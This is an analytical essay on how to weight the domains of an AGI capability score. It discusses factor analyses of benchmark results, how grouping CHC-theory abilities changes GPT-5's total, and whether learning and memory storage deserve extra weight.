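Haznitrama and colleagues analysed the scores of 156 models on ten well-known benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. The table gives the benchmarks' loadings on this factor and the weights each formula produces.

| Benchmark | Loading | λ_i / Σ λ_j | λ_i / (1 − λ_i²), scaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.943 | 10.9% | 20.5% |
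| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.926 | 10.7% | 15.7% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.922 | 10.7% | 14.8% |
| AA-LCR (reasoning about long documents) | 0.875 | 10.1% | 9.0% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.870 | 10.1% | 8.6% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 0.861 | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 0.834 | 9.7% | 6.6% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 0.825 | 9.5% | 6.2% |
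| τ-Bench (customer service with software tools) | 0.818 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) | 0.768 | 8.9% | 4.5% |

The loadings are so similar that weights proportional to them are almost equal. Assigning these ten weights to the ten domains of the AGI Score, in any order, would change GPT-5's 57% total by at most 1.9 points.

The precise formula turns small differences in loading into large differences in weight, because 1 − λ_i² shrinks quickly as a loading approaches 1. It gives half the total weight to the three benchmarks with the highest loadings. GPT-5 could score anywhere from 43% to 71%, depending on how these weights are assigned to the AGI Score's domains. The weights are also unstable. If GPQA Diamond's loading were 0.97 instead of 0.943, its weight would rise from 20.5% to 33%, and at 0.91 it would fall to 14%.

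Deriving weights this way adds very little precision. If the one-factor model is right, an equally weighted total of the ten benchmarks correlates with the factor at 0.984, and the best possible weighted total correlates at 0.987.

Estimating the shared factor is a strange goal for an AGI score that is meant to prioritize breadth. GPQA Diamond gets the largest weight because it is the best indicator of what the ten benchmarks have in common. An evaluator who cared only about that common part could drop the other nine.

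The analysis also can't supply weights for hearing, speed or memory storage, because none of the ten benchmarks mainly tests those domains.

### One factor, three factors or eight

In the first study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed only 29 models on 27 tasks. (Burnell is also the first author of DeepMind's list of ten faculties.) The researchers chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which balances fit against simplicity. This gave three factors, which they named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Together the three accounted for 82% of the variance.

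The factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second, Bayesian analysis, which is better suited to small samples, produced much the same factors. Language models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50), so the same training might improve one ability and damage another.

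In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) tried to fit CHC theory directly to the test scores of 591 language models. They assigned twelve tests to four broad abilities: fluid reasoning, domain-specific knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. This four-ability structure failed, producing impossible negative variances. A general factor plus one smaller factor for knowledge and reading combined did fit, but only after they allowed three pairs of tests to correlate beyond what the factors explained. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people, and the tests' average loading on it was 0.81.

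Even a group of weak models will have a strong general factor in this sense if the better models are better at everything. Ilić and Gignac called the factor they found "artificial general ability" and left open whether it reflected intelligence or only trained achievement.

These early studies are now mostly of historical interest because they cover models such as GPT-3 and the first Llamas. Ryan Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, has the largest sample, covering 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. The newest large study is Louis Zhu's *One Capability or Many?*, which uses leaderboard data from July 2026. Four of its twelve benchmarks imitate paid work, and they didn't form a separate factor.

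| Study | Models | Tests | Factors kept | Share of variance for the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 3 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 2 | 65.6% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 5 | 72% of what the tests share |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 1 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 1 | 79% |

The percentages aren't fully comparable because the last two rows come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total that captures the most variance of any kind, including noise and variance specific to one test. The choice of method can change the percentage a lot. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) tested models on eight tasks in Danish, such as questions from the citizenship test. They report that one factor explained 95% of the variance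 in a factor analysis, but the first principal component explained 75%.

The number of factors depends on both the data and the rule for keeping factors. Zhu mentions a 2026 study by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks. It used Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, along with a threshold for the total variance explained. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) kept three factors because the structure stayed stable and interpretable when the data were split at random. Even parallel analysis gets the number wrong in about a quarter of cases, according to research that Ilić and Gignac cite.

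Naming the factors is even harder, because studies assign the same test to different abilities. HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a scene, loaded on comprehension in the 2023 study. Ilić and Gignac classified it as fluid reasoning, and *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* assigns it to "procedural commonsense". TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, was among the strongest indicators of reasoning in 2023 but now has a separate factor, "misconception resistance". Someone who gave reasoning 20% of an AGI score would therefore use quite different tests depending on which study they followed.

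### How the choice of tests changes the loadings

Adding a near copy of a test raises the original test's loading as well as the pair's combined share of the total weight. Suppose three tests all correlate at 0.5. Their loadings are equal, so each gets a third of the weight. If a fourth test is added that correlates at 0.98 with one of them and at 0.5 with the other two, the two near-identical tests load 0.92 on the first principal component and the others load 0.73. With weights proportional to these loadings, the pair gets 56% of the total, compared with 50% if all four tests counted equally.

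Real data contain such copies. Ilić and Gignac used three knowledge tests, covering subjects from ethics and law to health and marketing, that correlated with each other at 0.98 to 0.99. In people, knowledge of medicine and knowledge of marketing are much more distinct.

By contrast, a test that is unlike the rest gets little weight. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, and the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on general benchmarks. Ten models are too few for a reliable estimate, but taken at face value, this correlation would give visual induction a tiny weight. It could equally be a reason to keep the test, since the other benchmarks can't replace it.

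### Model size and release date

A general factor can appear even if models have no general ability. Suppose every benchmark measures a separate skill, but larger models are better at all of them, and size accounts for half the variance in each score. Any two benchmarks would then correlate at 0.5, and a factor analysis would find one factor, model size, with a loading of 0.71 on every benchmark.

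Some evidence supports this. A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the adjustable values in its network. Size correlated at 0.54 with the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's sample, and at about 0.6 with the Danish ranking in the 38 open models whose size Holm and colleagues knew. In the 2023 study, the logarithm of size correlated with the three factors at 0.49 to 0.70.

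Kearns tried to separate model size from ability. For each of the 19 tasks, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count. Size explained 52% of the variance on a task about humorous changes to names, but only 12% on one about working out who is lying. He then subtracted each predicted score from the actual score and correlated the differences across tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

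If size explains a share s of the variance on every task, removing it changes a correlation r to:

(r − s) / (1 − s)

If s is 0.31, within the range that Kearns found, the correlation falls from 0.64 to 0.48. It would fall to about zero if size were the whole explanation. Size therefore explains part of the correlation between scores, but models of the same size still differ in something fairly general.

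Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. An ordinary factor analysis gave him one dominant factor, with 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. He then built what he calls a structured capabilities model, which makes two changes. It lets size influence each ability directly:

ability = w × log(size) + remainder

It also stretches the scores near the top and bottom of the scale. On a task where guessing doesn't help, an improvement from 90% to 95% counts almost four times as much as one from 50% to 55%. In this model the dominant factor disappeared, leaving three main factors with 41%, 36% and 14%.

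However, Kearns also ran a version that stretched the scores but left size out, and it gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). So the stretching, rather than the information about size, seems to have split the factor. A general factor could still exist, because his model allows the new factors to correlate with each other, as Thurstone's clusters did. Including size did improve the model's results on measures that reward simplicity. On unseen tasks, the structured model also predicted scores with less average error than principal components did, but the difference was well within the range of chance.

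Factor analysis of the raw scores suggests one dominant ability, while analysis of the stretched scores suggests two of similar size plus a smaller one. Both analyses meet the usual standards of fit and use the same models' answers to the same questions, which makes it hard to derive weights from them.

Developers of the leading models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release date explained about half the variance in the general factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date from every benchmark, the largest of three factors fell from 74.5% of the shared variance to 59.6%. Training compute, where known, added little to what release date explained.

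Zhu points out that date isn't just noise, because newer models are better. Likewise, if adding parameters improves a model at nearly everything, size may be a cause of general ability rather than a substitute for it. But this doesn't justify the weights. A benchmark would get a high loading largely because scores on it improve reliably as developers build bigger and newer models, which is useful for forecasting but is little evidence of how much the ability matters to a general mind.

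Shared training could have a similar effect. Developers tend to copy each other's methods, and a company that adds mathematics problems to its training data often adds code and science questions too. Scores on all three would then rise together even if the skills had nothing else in common.

Zhu also tested whether using a single factor loses useful information. He hid one benchmark at a time and predicted the models' scores on it from the other eleven. Three factors predicted the hidden scores on the work-related benchmarks slightly better than one did, reducing the squared error by about 4% of a benchmark's variance. This was true for linear prediction methods, which were the most accurate, but one factor did better with methods based on decision trees. Parallel analysis had kept only one factor, so the number of factors the data support can depend on the test used.

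### Families of models

Factor analysis treats each row of data as an independent observation. People in a psychologist's sample are usually unrelated, but many language models are modified versions of the same original. Kearns's data came from a leaderboard with 4,576 models but only 64 architectures. In Zhu's data, the same model can appear several times at different levels of reasoning effort.

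Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If a sample of n cases comes in groups of m, and group membership accounts for a share ρ of the variance, the sample is about as informative about an average as this many independent cases:

n / (1 + (m − 1) ρ)

If 156 models came in families of six and family accounted for 80% of the variance, they would provide about as much information as 31 unrelated models (156 / 5). With so few, an analyst could not reliably distinguish a loading of 0.94 from one of 0.91, a difference that changes GPQA Diamond's weight by about six points under the precise formula.

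Researchers have two ways to deal with related models. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and removed near duplicates by comparing their scores, names and sizes. Results from samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models were very similar, which is reassuring, although models with different names can still share an ancestor. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps related models and accounts for family in its statistical model. Each family has its own underlying abilities, which measure how efficiently it turns size and training data into performance.

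Even with a perfect correction, it would be unclear what population the tested models represent. A psychologist who tests 1,000 randomly chosen adults can generalize to the adult population, but language models have no comparable population, because companies decide which ones to build and tend to release only those that did well in private tests. The mix of available models also changes every few months, and the loadings may change with it.

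### Abilities that few models have

Like regression, factor analysis cannot assign a weight to long-term memory storage while every model scores zero on it, because the domain then has no loading.

The problem continues after the first models succeed. Suppose a system either can or can't store memories, the general factor follows a bell curve, and the systems with memory are always those highest on the factor. Memory storage then has its highest possible loading. The table assumes nine other domains with loadings of 0.85 and weights proportional to loadings.

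| Share of models that can store memories | Highest possible loading | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Undefined | None |
| 1% | 0.27 | 3.4% |
| 10% | 0.58 | 7.1% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 9.4% |
| 90% | 0.58 | 7.1% |
| 99% | 0.27 | 3.4% |
| 100% | Undefined | None |

The weight on memory rises as more models have it, peaks when half of them do, and falls back to zero when all of them do, even though memory's importance to general intelligence is the same in every row.

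If the weights came from a factor analysis of only GPT-4 and GPT-5, the seven domains in which GPT-5 improved would share the whole weight equally, because all the domains in which two systems differ correlate perfectly. GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 71%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 29%. Two systems are too few for a serious factor analysis, but a larger sample in which every system scored zero on memory storage would also drop that domain, and the total would rise because it no longer measured one of the main things the systems lack.

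## How splitting or merging categories changes the score

Factor analysis can't yet supply weights for an AGI score, so equal weights remain the default. But with equal weights, how much an ability counts depends on how abilities are divided into categories. If a grader splits one of the ten domains in two, there are eleven domains worth 9.1% each. The divided ability then gets 18.2%, twice as much as any other, although nobody has argued that it matters more.

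### Merging and splitting the published domains

Older versions of CHC theory treated long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability. GPT-5 scored 0% on storage and 40% on retrieval, so it would score 20% on a merged domain. Its average would then rise from 57% across ten domains to 61.1% across nine, and GPT-4's would rise from 27% to 27.8%.

By contrast, merging general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics into one category lowers both models' totals. GPT-5 averages 96.7% on these three, so counting them once instead of three times reduces its total to 47.1%. GPT-4's total falls to 18.8%.

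Suppose a grader merges k of the n domains. If m is the system's average score on those k domains and s̄ is its average on all n, then:

Change = (k − 1)(s̄ − m) / (n − k + 1)

Merging GPT-5's two memory domains raises its total by (57 − 20) / 9 = 4.1 points. Merging raises the total when a system scores below its overall average on the merged abilities, and lowers it when the system scores above that average.

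Splitting a strong domain therefore raises the total. If a developer counted arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus as five domains, GPT-5's total would rise to 69.3% with no change to the model.

A split can also reverse a ranking. In this invented example, each system does equally well on storage and retrieval:

| | Reasoning | Memory | Total with one memory category | Total with storage and retrieval separate |
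|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 40% | 60% | 53.3% |
| System B | 50% | 60% | 55% | 56.7% |

System B overtakes System A when memory's weight rises from half the total to two-thirds. Changing the weights can't put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, because GPT-5 did at least as well on all 47 parts of the AGI Score.

### Where the two memory domains come from

CHC has separated storage from retrieval since Joel Schneider and Kevin McGrew's 2018 revision, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* also lists long-term storage as a broad ability of its own. Reynolds separates the two as well, but he says he does so "for analytic clarity" and that the split doesn't reflect CHC's factor structure, which was true only of older versions of the theory.

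*A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* supports splitting off retrieval fluency as a separate ability, but its results raise questions about whether existing tests measure a valid storage ability.

Test publishers have been slower to separate storage from retrieval. The third and fourth editions of the Woodcock–Johnson battery report a single score for both. In the fifth edition, the publisher, Riverside Insights, lists a story-recall test under long-term storage and a word-retrieval test under retrieval fluency. A grader who used the fourth edition's categories would therefore count long-term memory as one category instead of the two in the fifth.

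Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI Score combines processing speed and reaction speed, which CHC theory separates. If the reading, writing, arithmetic, searching and comparing tasks formed one domain and reaction speed formed another, GPT-5 would score 60% on the first and 0% on the second, and its total would fall to 54.5%.

Merging memory and splitting speed gives the ten main abilities on McGrew's older list, excluding specialist knowledge and the physical and sensory abilities. GPT-5 scores 58% on that list, almost the same as its published total, because the two changes nearly cancel out.

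According to *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age*, the number of broad abilities has also grown from Cattell's original two to eight or ten, and leading experts now think research supports perhaps 20. With equal weights, fluid reasoning would be worth 50% of the score on Cattell's list and 5% on a list of 20. Working memory capacity, once a narrow ability in Carroll's bottom level, would have gained a full share of the score when it became a broad ability.

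*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that earlier theory fixed the ten domains, so nobody who has seen a model's results can drop its weak domains without openly revising the definition. This protects against a developer who wants to split mathematics into five domains. But several versions of CHC theory existed before anyone graded GPT-5, so fixing the list in advance doesn't show which version to use.

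### Groupings that researchers have used

On their website, Hendrycks and colleagues group the domains under four headings: acquired knowledge, perception, central executive and output. The headings don't affect the score, but if each were worth 25%, split evenly among its domains, GPT-5 would score 53.5%. This assumes that knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics fall under acquired knowledge, vision and hearing under perception, speed under output, and the other four domains under central executive. Speed would make up a quarter of the total because it would have a heading to itself, while mathematics would make up only 8.3%.

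*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reduces the domains to fluid and crystallized ability to model how relying on AI might change people's thinking. Reasoning, working memory and speed make up the fluid part, on which GPT-5 scores 46.7%. Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and the two long-term memory domains make up the crystallized part, on which it scores 66.0%. The paper leaves out vision and hearing because they belong to neither part. The two scores average 56.3%, although the model combines them with a different formula.

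Da Pelo and colleagues use a more unusual grouping to measure how general a system is, as part of a wider assessment of whether it resembles human cognition. They give 12.5% of the generality score to each of four cognitive domains: quantitative knowledge, fluid reasoning, visual processing, and language and verbal knowledge. They give the remaining 50% to a fifth domain, sensory and motor abilities, because they consider the body central to human cognition. They leave out memory and speed, which another part of the assessment is meant to cover.

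Da Pelo and colleagues score each domain 0, 0.5 or 1, but the published percentages can be used to estimate the effect of their weights, which make sensory and motor abilities half of the total. If hearing counts as part of language, GPT-5 averages 73.3% on the four cognitive domains. With a zero for the fifth domain, sensory and motor abilities, it scores 36.7% overall. It would score 58.7% if all five domains counted equally, and the 22-point difference comes entirely from the weighting. Da Pelo and colleagues also include visual processing in both halves, so a system that can't see could lose credit twice.

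The table applies these groupings and others to the published scores. Woodcock groups CHC abilities under three headings: acquired knowledge, thinking abilities and cognitive efficiency. The calculation puts working memory and speed under efficiency, and reasoning, vision, hearing and long-term memory under thinking.

| Grouping | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten published domains | 27.0% | 57.0% |
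| Storage and retrieval merged | 27.8% | 61.1% |
| Processing and reaction speed separated | 27.3% | 54.5% |
| Both of these changes | 28.0% | 58.0% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics merged | 18.8% | 47.1% |
| Four website headings | 26.3% | 53.5% |
| Woodcock's three headings | 31.0% | 57.9% |
| Fluid and crystallized | 30.3% | 56.3% |
| Da Pelo and colleagues' weights | 10.8% | 36.7% |

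Most of the totals for GPT-5 are within five points of the published 57%, so that score is not an outlier. This is partly luck, because groupings that merge GPT-5's strong domains often merge its weak ones too, and the effects offset each other.

### The same problem in probability, voting and indices

The usual argument for equal weights is that nobody knows which domain matters more. The corresponding rule in probability theory, the principle of indifference, treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to think one more likely than another. The economist John Maynard Keynes showed in 1921 that this rule can contradict itself. Suppose someone who knows nothing about populations has to guess where a man lives. If the options are France and the British Isles, France gets a probability of 1/2. If the options are France, Great Britain and Ireland, France gets 1/3, although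 the person has learned nothing new.

Voting theorists have a similar concern about near-identical candidates, known as clones. Under a rule that satisfies "independence of clones", adding a near-copy of one candidate doesn't change whether an unrelated candidate wins. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) applies this idea to AI benchmarks by treating tasks as voters that rank the systems. Adding a near-copy of a task is then like giving one voter a second vote. Because tasks, unlike voters in an election, don't have to count equally, near-copies can split one weight between them. On this view, equal weights make sense if every task is equally different from every other.

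People who build indices, such as rankings of countries, call the problem double counting. *Chapter 6 Weights* discusses an index with 27 indicators grouped into "pillars". If several indicators reflect the same trend, counting each separately counts the trend more than once. Weighting the indicators equally also gives more weight to pillars that contain more of them. The AGI Score would have this problem if its 47 parts counted equally. Speed's ten parts would make up 21% of the total, while memory retrieval's two would make up 4%. GPT-5 would score 53.7% with these weights.

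The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) recommends studying how indicators relate to each other before choosing weights, to find groups that are statistically similar and check whether the index is balanced. The European Commission's *10 step pocket guide to composite indicators and scoreboards* advises considering whether the weights should account for correlations. Neither implies that correlated indicators must always be given less weight.

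### Assigning weights down a tree

One remedy is to fix the weights of a few large categories and divide each weight among the abilities in that category. If long-term memory is one of nine equal domains, it has 11.1% of the total. Splitting it into storage and retrieval gives each about 5.6% and does not change the weights of the other domains. GPT-5 would score 61.1% with or without the split.

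This protects the total from splits lower down, but it assumes that the top categories are right and that someone can justify their weights. CHC theory doesn't help much with choosing these categories, because the level above the broad abilities contains only g. Anyone who wants three or four large categories has to choose them on other grounds, as Da Pelo and colleagues did when they gave half the weight to sensory and motor abilities.

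The overall score also depends on which category each ability is assigned to. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* tests this by moving the two long-term memory domains from the crystallized category to the fluid one. GPT-5's crystallized score rises from 66.0% to 96.7% and its fluid score falls from 46.7% to 36.0%, so the simple average of the two rises from 56.3% to 66.3%. Leaving long-term memory out of both categories raises the average to 71.7%. Adding vision and hearing to either category changes the average by at most 2.3 points.

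### Discounting similar domains

A grader could instead keep all the domains but give less weight to those that resemble each other. One simple rule is:

w_i ∝ 1 / (1 + the sum of domain i's correlations with the other domains)

If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics correlated at 0.5 with each other and every other correlation were zero, each of the three would get half the weight of any other domain, and GPT-5 would score 50%. If the three correlated perfectly, they would share one domain's weight and GPT-5 would score 47.1%, the same as if the grader had merged them. If every pair of domains correlated equally, the rule would leave all ten weights at 10%.

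This is nearly the opposite of weighting by factor loadings, which gives more weight to tests that correlate with the others. This approach also assumes that correlated domains are redundant. Two abilities might improve together because bigger models are better at both, and a system could still need both. The OECD handbook warns that correlations don't necessarily show how much an indicator influences what an index is meant to measure. It also advises against this kind of analysis when the sample is small compared with the number of indicators, and the AGI Score has ten domains but published results for only two systems.

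Berriaud and Wattenhofer let the designer choose any suitable measure of distance between tasks, so the measure doesn't have to rely on correlations alone. Tasks that are close together share some of their weight. The designer could calculate distances from ADeLe's ratings of what each question requires, without needing scores from hundreds of models. But the designer would still have to decide which of ADeLe's 18 scales to use and how much each should count, which raises some of the same questions as choosing the weights.

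They also prove that no weighting method can satisfy every reasonable demand. With one reasoning task and three very similar memory tasks, reasoning and memory each get half the weight. If the memory tasks are all equally similar, each should get 1/6. If two of them are much closer to each other than to the third, those two should get 1/8 each and the third should get 1/4.

Now suppose the differences between the memory tasks shrink almost to nothing. The two arrangements become nearly identical, yet the third task's weight is 1/6 in one and 1/4 in the other. In the second arrangement, it also gets twice the weight of tasks that are almost the same. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore drop the requirement that a group of near-copies always keep the same total weight. They instead require that adding a near-copy barely change the weights of tasks that are sufficiently different from it.

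### Reporting a range of groupings

A grader who can't justify one grouping over the others could publish the totals for several. Reynolds already asks evaluators to report how the total changes as they vary the balance between human loadings and judgment, and they could vary the list of categories in the same way.

The result depends on which groupings count as defensible. There are 115,975 ways to sort the ten domains into groups, and if every group gets equal weight, GPT-5's total ranges from 31.7% to 82.5%. The lowest total comes from putting memory storage in one group and the other nine domains in another. The highest comes from keeping knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics separate and merging the other seven. Hardly anyone would defend either grouping. Without Da Pelo and colleagues' weights, which require a body, the groupings in the table give totals from 47.1% to 61.1%.

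Averaging the scores from different groupings wouldn't remove the problem, because the grader would still have to decide how much each grouping counts. Ten slightly different ways of dividing memory could outweigh a single way of dividing perception, just as near-copies of a task can dominate a benchmark.

Reporting a separate range for each system can also make a comparison look less certain than it is. Across all 115,975 groupings, GPT-4's total runs from 9.0% to 52.1%, which overlaps with GPT-5's range. But GPT-5 leads by at least 10.7 points when both are scored with the same grouping. A grader comparing two systems should calculate the gap under each grouping and report the range of gaps.

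## Whether abilities that enable learning should count for more

Most of the weights considered so far are for the ten domains as separate achievements, but some abilities help a system acquire others. A system that can learn and remember could acquire calculus, for example, but knowing calculus wouldn't give it a memory. Some researchers therefore think a system's ability to acquire competence matters more to general intelligence than the competence it already has.

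### The case for giving learning more weight

Raymond Cattell's investment theory is an early version of this idea. It holds that people build crystallized knowledge by investing their fluid ability, time and interest in learning. If two pupils take the same lessons, the one who works out new ideas faster should end up knowing more. A vocabulary test would then mostly measure what someone has already learned, while a reasoning test would show how much they could gain from further learning.

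Investment, or using reasoning to build knowledge, depends on at least two domains in the AGI Score, reasoning to work something out and memory storage to keep it. GPT-5 scored 70% on reasoning and 0% on storage, so it can often solve a new problem but can't retain what it learned for the next conversation. Its knowledge came from OpenAI's training, not from its own experience in use.

Investment theory doesn't settle which domains deserve extra weight, because knowledge also speeds up learning, so almost every domain enables some learning. For example, someone who knows algebra learns physics faster, and a good reader can learn from any book.

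François Chollet made learning the core of his 2019 definition of intelligence, which is how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. In simplified form, its efficiency on one task is:

Efficiency = generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalization difficulty is how much the test differs from what the system has practised. Suppose two systems with the same prior knowledge become equally good at a new game, but one needs 100 practice games and the other needs 10,000. The one that needed 100 is more intelligent by this definition, although both would score the same on a test of skill.

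Some definitions of AGI also emphasise learning. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson argued in 2005 for educable systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. Burnell and colleagues quote a definition from a 2007 book that includes learning to solve problems the system didn't know about when it was created. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. A system that knew no chemistry but could learn it as fast as a student might meet these definitions, but it would lose points on the AGI Score until it had learned some.

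### How the weight depends on the time horizon

Suppose one system scores 70% at a job and never improves. Another starts at 40%, gains 5 points a month and stops at 100%.

| Time horizon | Fixed system, throughout | Learner, at the end | Learner, average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 45% | 42.5% |
| 6 months | 70% | 70% | 55% |
| 12 months | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| 24 months | 70% | 100% | 85% |

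The learner catches up with the fixed system after six months, but its average takes twelve months to catch up because it starts behind. An employer who needs help for a month should choose the fixed system, and one who needs help for two years should choose the learner.

The same model gives a weight for learning. Let s be a system's starting score and L its learning score, where 100% means gaining 5 points a month and 50% means gaining 2.5. Until the system reaches 100%, its average score over T months is:

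Average = s + 0.025 × T × L

For a horizon of one month, the weights on starting skill and learning are in the ratio 1 to 0.025, so learning gets 2.4% of the total. For a year, it gets 23%. The 10% that the AGI Score gives to memory storage would suit a horizon of about four and a half months. These figures depend on the invented learning rate, but the weight on learning rises with the horizon whatever the rate. Someone who proposes a larger weight for learning therefore needs to specify the horizon.

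### A larger weight, a multiplier or a minimum

A grader could build learning into the AGI Score in several ways. Let M be the score for memory storage and A the average of the other nine domains. The next table compares three rules:

- **Larger weight:** storage gets 30% of the total, so the score is 0.7A + 0.3M.
- **Multiplier:** a system with no storage loses half its score on everything else, so the score is A × (0.5 + 0.5M).
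- **Minimum:** the published weights stay the same, but a system can't qualify as an AGI unless M is at least 70%.

| System | Larger weight | Multiplier | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21.0% | 15.0% | 27%, fails |
| GPT-5 | 44.3% | 31.7% | 57%, fails |
| Full marks except for storage, which is 0% | 70% | 50% | 90%, fails |
| Full marks for storage, 50% on everything else | 65% | 50% | 55%, meets the minimum |

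With a larger weight, memory adds the same amount to the total regardless of a system's other abilities, so a system with a perfect memory and no other ability would score 30%. The multiplier gives that system zero, which fits investment theory better, because memory is only useful to a system that has something worth storing. But the size of the penalty is arbitrary. If the grader simply multiplied A by M, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, and the total would not show the progress between them.

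A minimum storage score suits someone who thinks that no amount of knowledge can make up for an inability to learn. It only makes a difference if AGI requires less than 100% overall, since a score of 100% already requires full marks for storage. A system can score 90% overall with zero on storage, but one that scores 95%, the level in Khoja's forecast, must have at least 50% on storage.

### Reynolds's measures of centrality and persistence

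Reynolds distinguishes structural centrality (other abilities build on this one), impact centrality (weakening it harms other domains) and stabilizing centrality (improving it makes the whole system more reliable). Processing speed might have moderate impact centrality, because slowing a system down hurts it on many tasks. It might have little structural or stabilizing centrality, because speed alone doesn't create new abilities or make existing ones last.

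To measure impact centrality, researchers would weaken one ability and divide the average drop in the other domains by the drop in that one. If they cut reasoning by 50 points and the other domains fell by an average of 20, reasoning's impact centrality would be 0.4. Storage could look unimportant in this experiment, because a system that has already learned mathematics can still pass a mathematics test on the day it loses the ability to store anything new. The damage would only show up over weeks, as the system failed to keep up with new material.

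Reynolds's durable learning index measures storage more directly. The tester teaches a system some material, checks that the system has learned it, and tests the system again after 24, 72 and 168 hours. Each test takes place in a fresh session without tools or the earlier conversation. The tester divides each later score by the score right after teaching, caps each ratio at 1, and averages the three ratios. A system that scores 80% after the lesson and then 60%, 40% and 20% has an index of (0.75 + 0.50 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.5. As a rough comparison, Reynolds suggests that people might retain 85% of such material after a day and 70% after a week.

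The formula doesn't subtract what the system knew before the lesson. Suppose a system scores 50% before teaching, 80% right after it and 50% in every later session. It has kept nothing from the lesson, but its index is 50 / 80 = 0.63. Testers can avoid this problem by teaching invented facts, or by dividing the remaining gain by the original gain, which here gives 0 / 30 = 0.

Reynolds has two other indices. One measures whether a system's strengths and weaknesses keep the same pattern when testing conditions change. A system whose scores all fall by half keeps the same pattern, so he reports the change in level separately. The other measures whether a system makes fewer mistakes over about five attempts with feedback. He multiplies all three indices and takes the cube root, so one weak result sharply lowers the combined score. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 give about 0.55, compared with an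 ordinary average of 0.67.

Reynolds also makes predictions that could prove him wrong. If storage supports other abilities, raising the durable learning index by 0.2 should improve planning and the use of tools over several sessions more than it improves speed or answers to one-off questions. He also predicts, less convincingly, that systems with poor durable learning will get worse at new reasoning problems after 72 hours. A language model whose parameters haven't changed should reason just as well after that delay, unless the problems depend on something from the earlier session.

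### Learning from context, notes and retraining

A system may not need to change its parameters to learn. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines learning as an update to a system's parameters, to information stored outside them, or to both:

(θ_new, s_new) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ (theta) is the model's parameters, s is its stored notes and skills, e is its experience, and U is the procedure that updates them. A model can also learn from examples earlier in a conversation, which researchers call in-context learning. Agents in 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, without any change to their parameters.

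Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long contexts as a workaround. They argue that rereading everything takes a lot of computation, can overload a model's attention and won't scale to tasks that need weeks of accumulated information. Agents have succeeded at day-long tasks, but this only partly answers the objection, because a day is how long the work would take a person. An agent that does it in an hour or two has much less to remember.

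Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much systems benefit from experience. In one of their six tasks, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, and scores more if it needs fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. The researchers ran every system both with its history and with a fresh start for each question, then calculated:

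Gain = (score with history − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that improves from 40% to 55% when the maximum is 100% has achieved 25% of the possible gain (15 of 60 percentage points). The table gives some of the averages across the six tasks.

| Model | Method | Share of available gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Keeps the whole conversation | 25.4% | $30.40 |
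| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, which shortens long conversations | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Writes its own notes | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which saves and retrieves memories automatically | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | Keeps the whole conversation | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4 | Writes its own notes | 7.8% | $14.30 |

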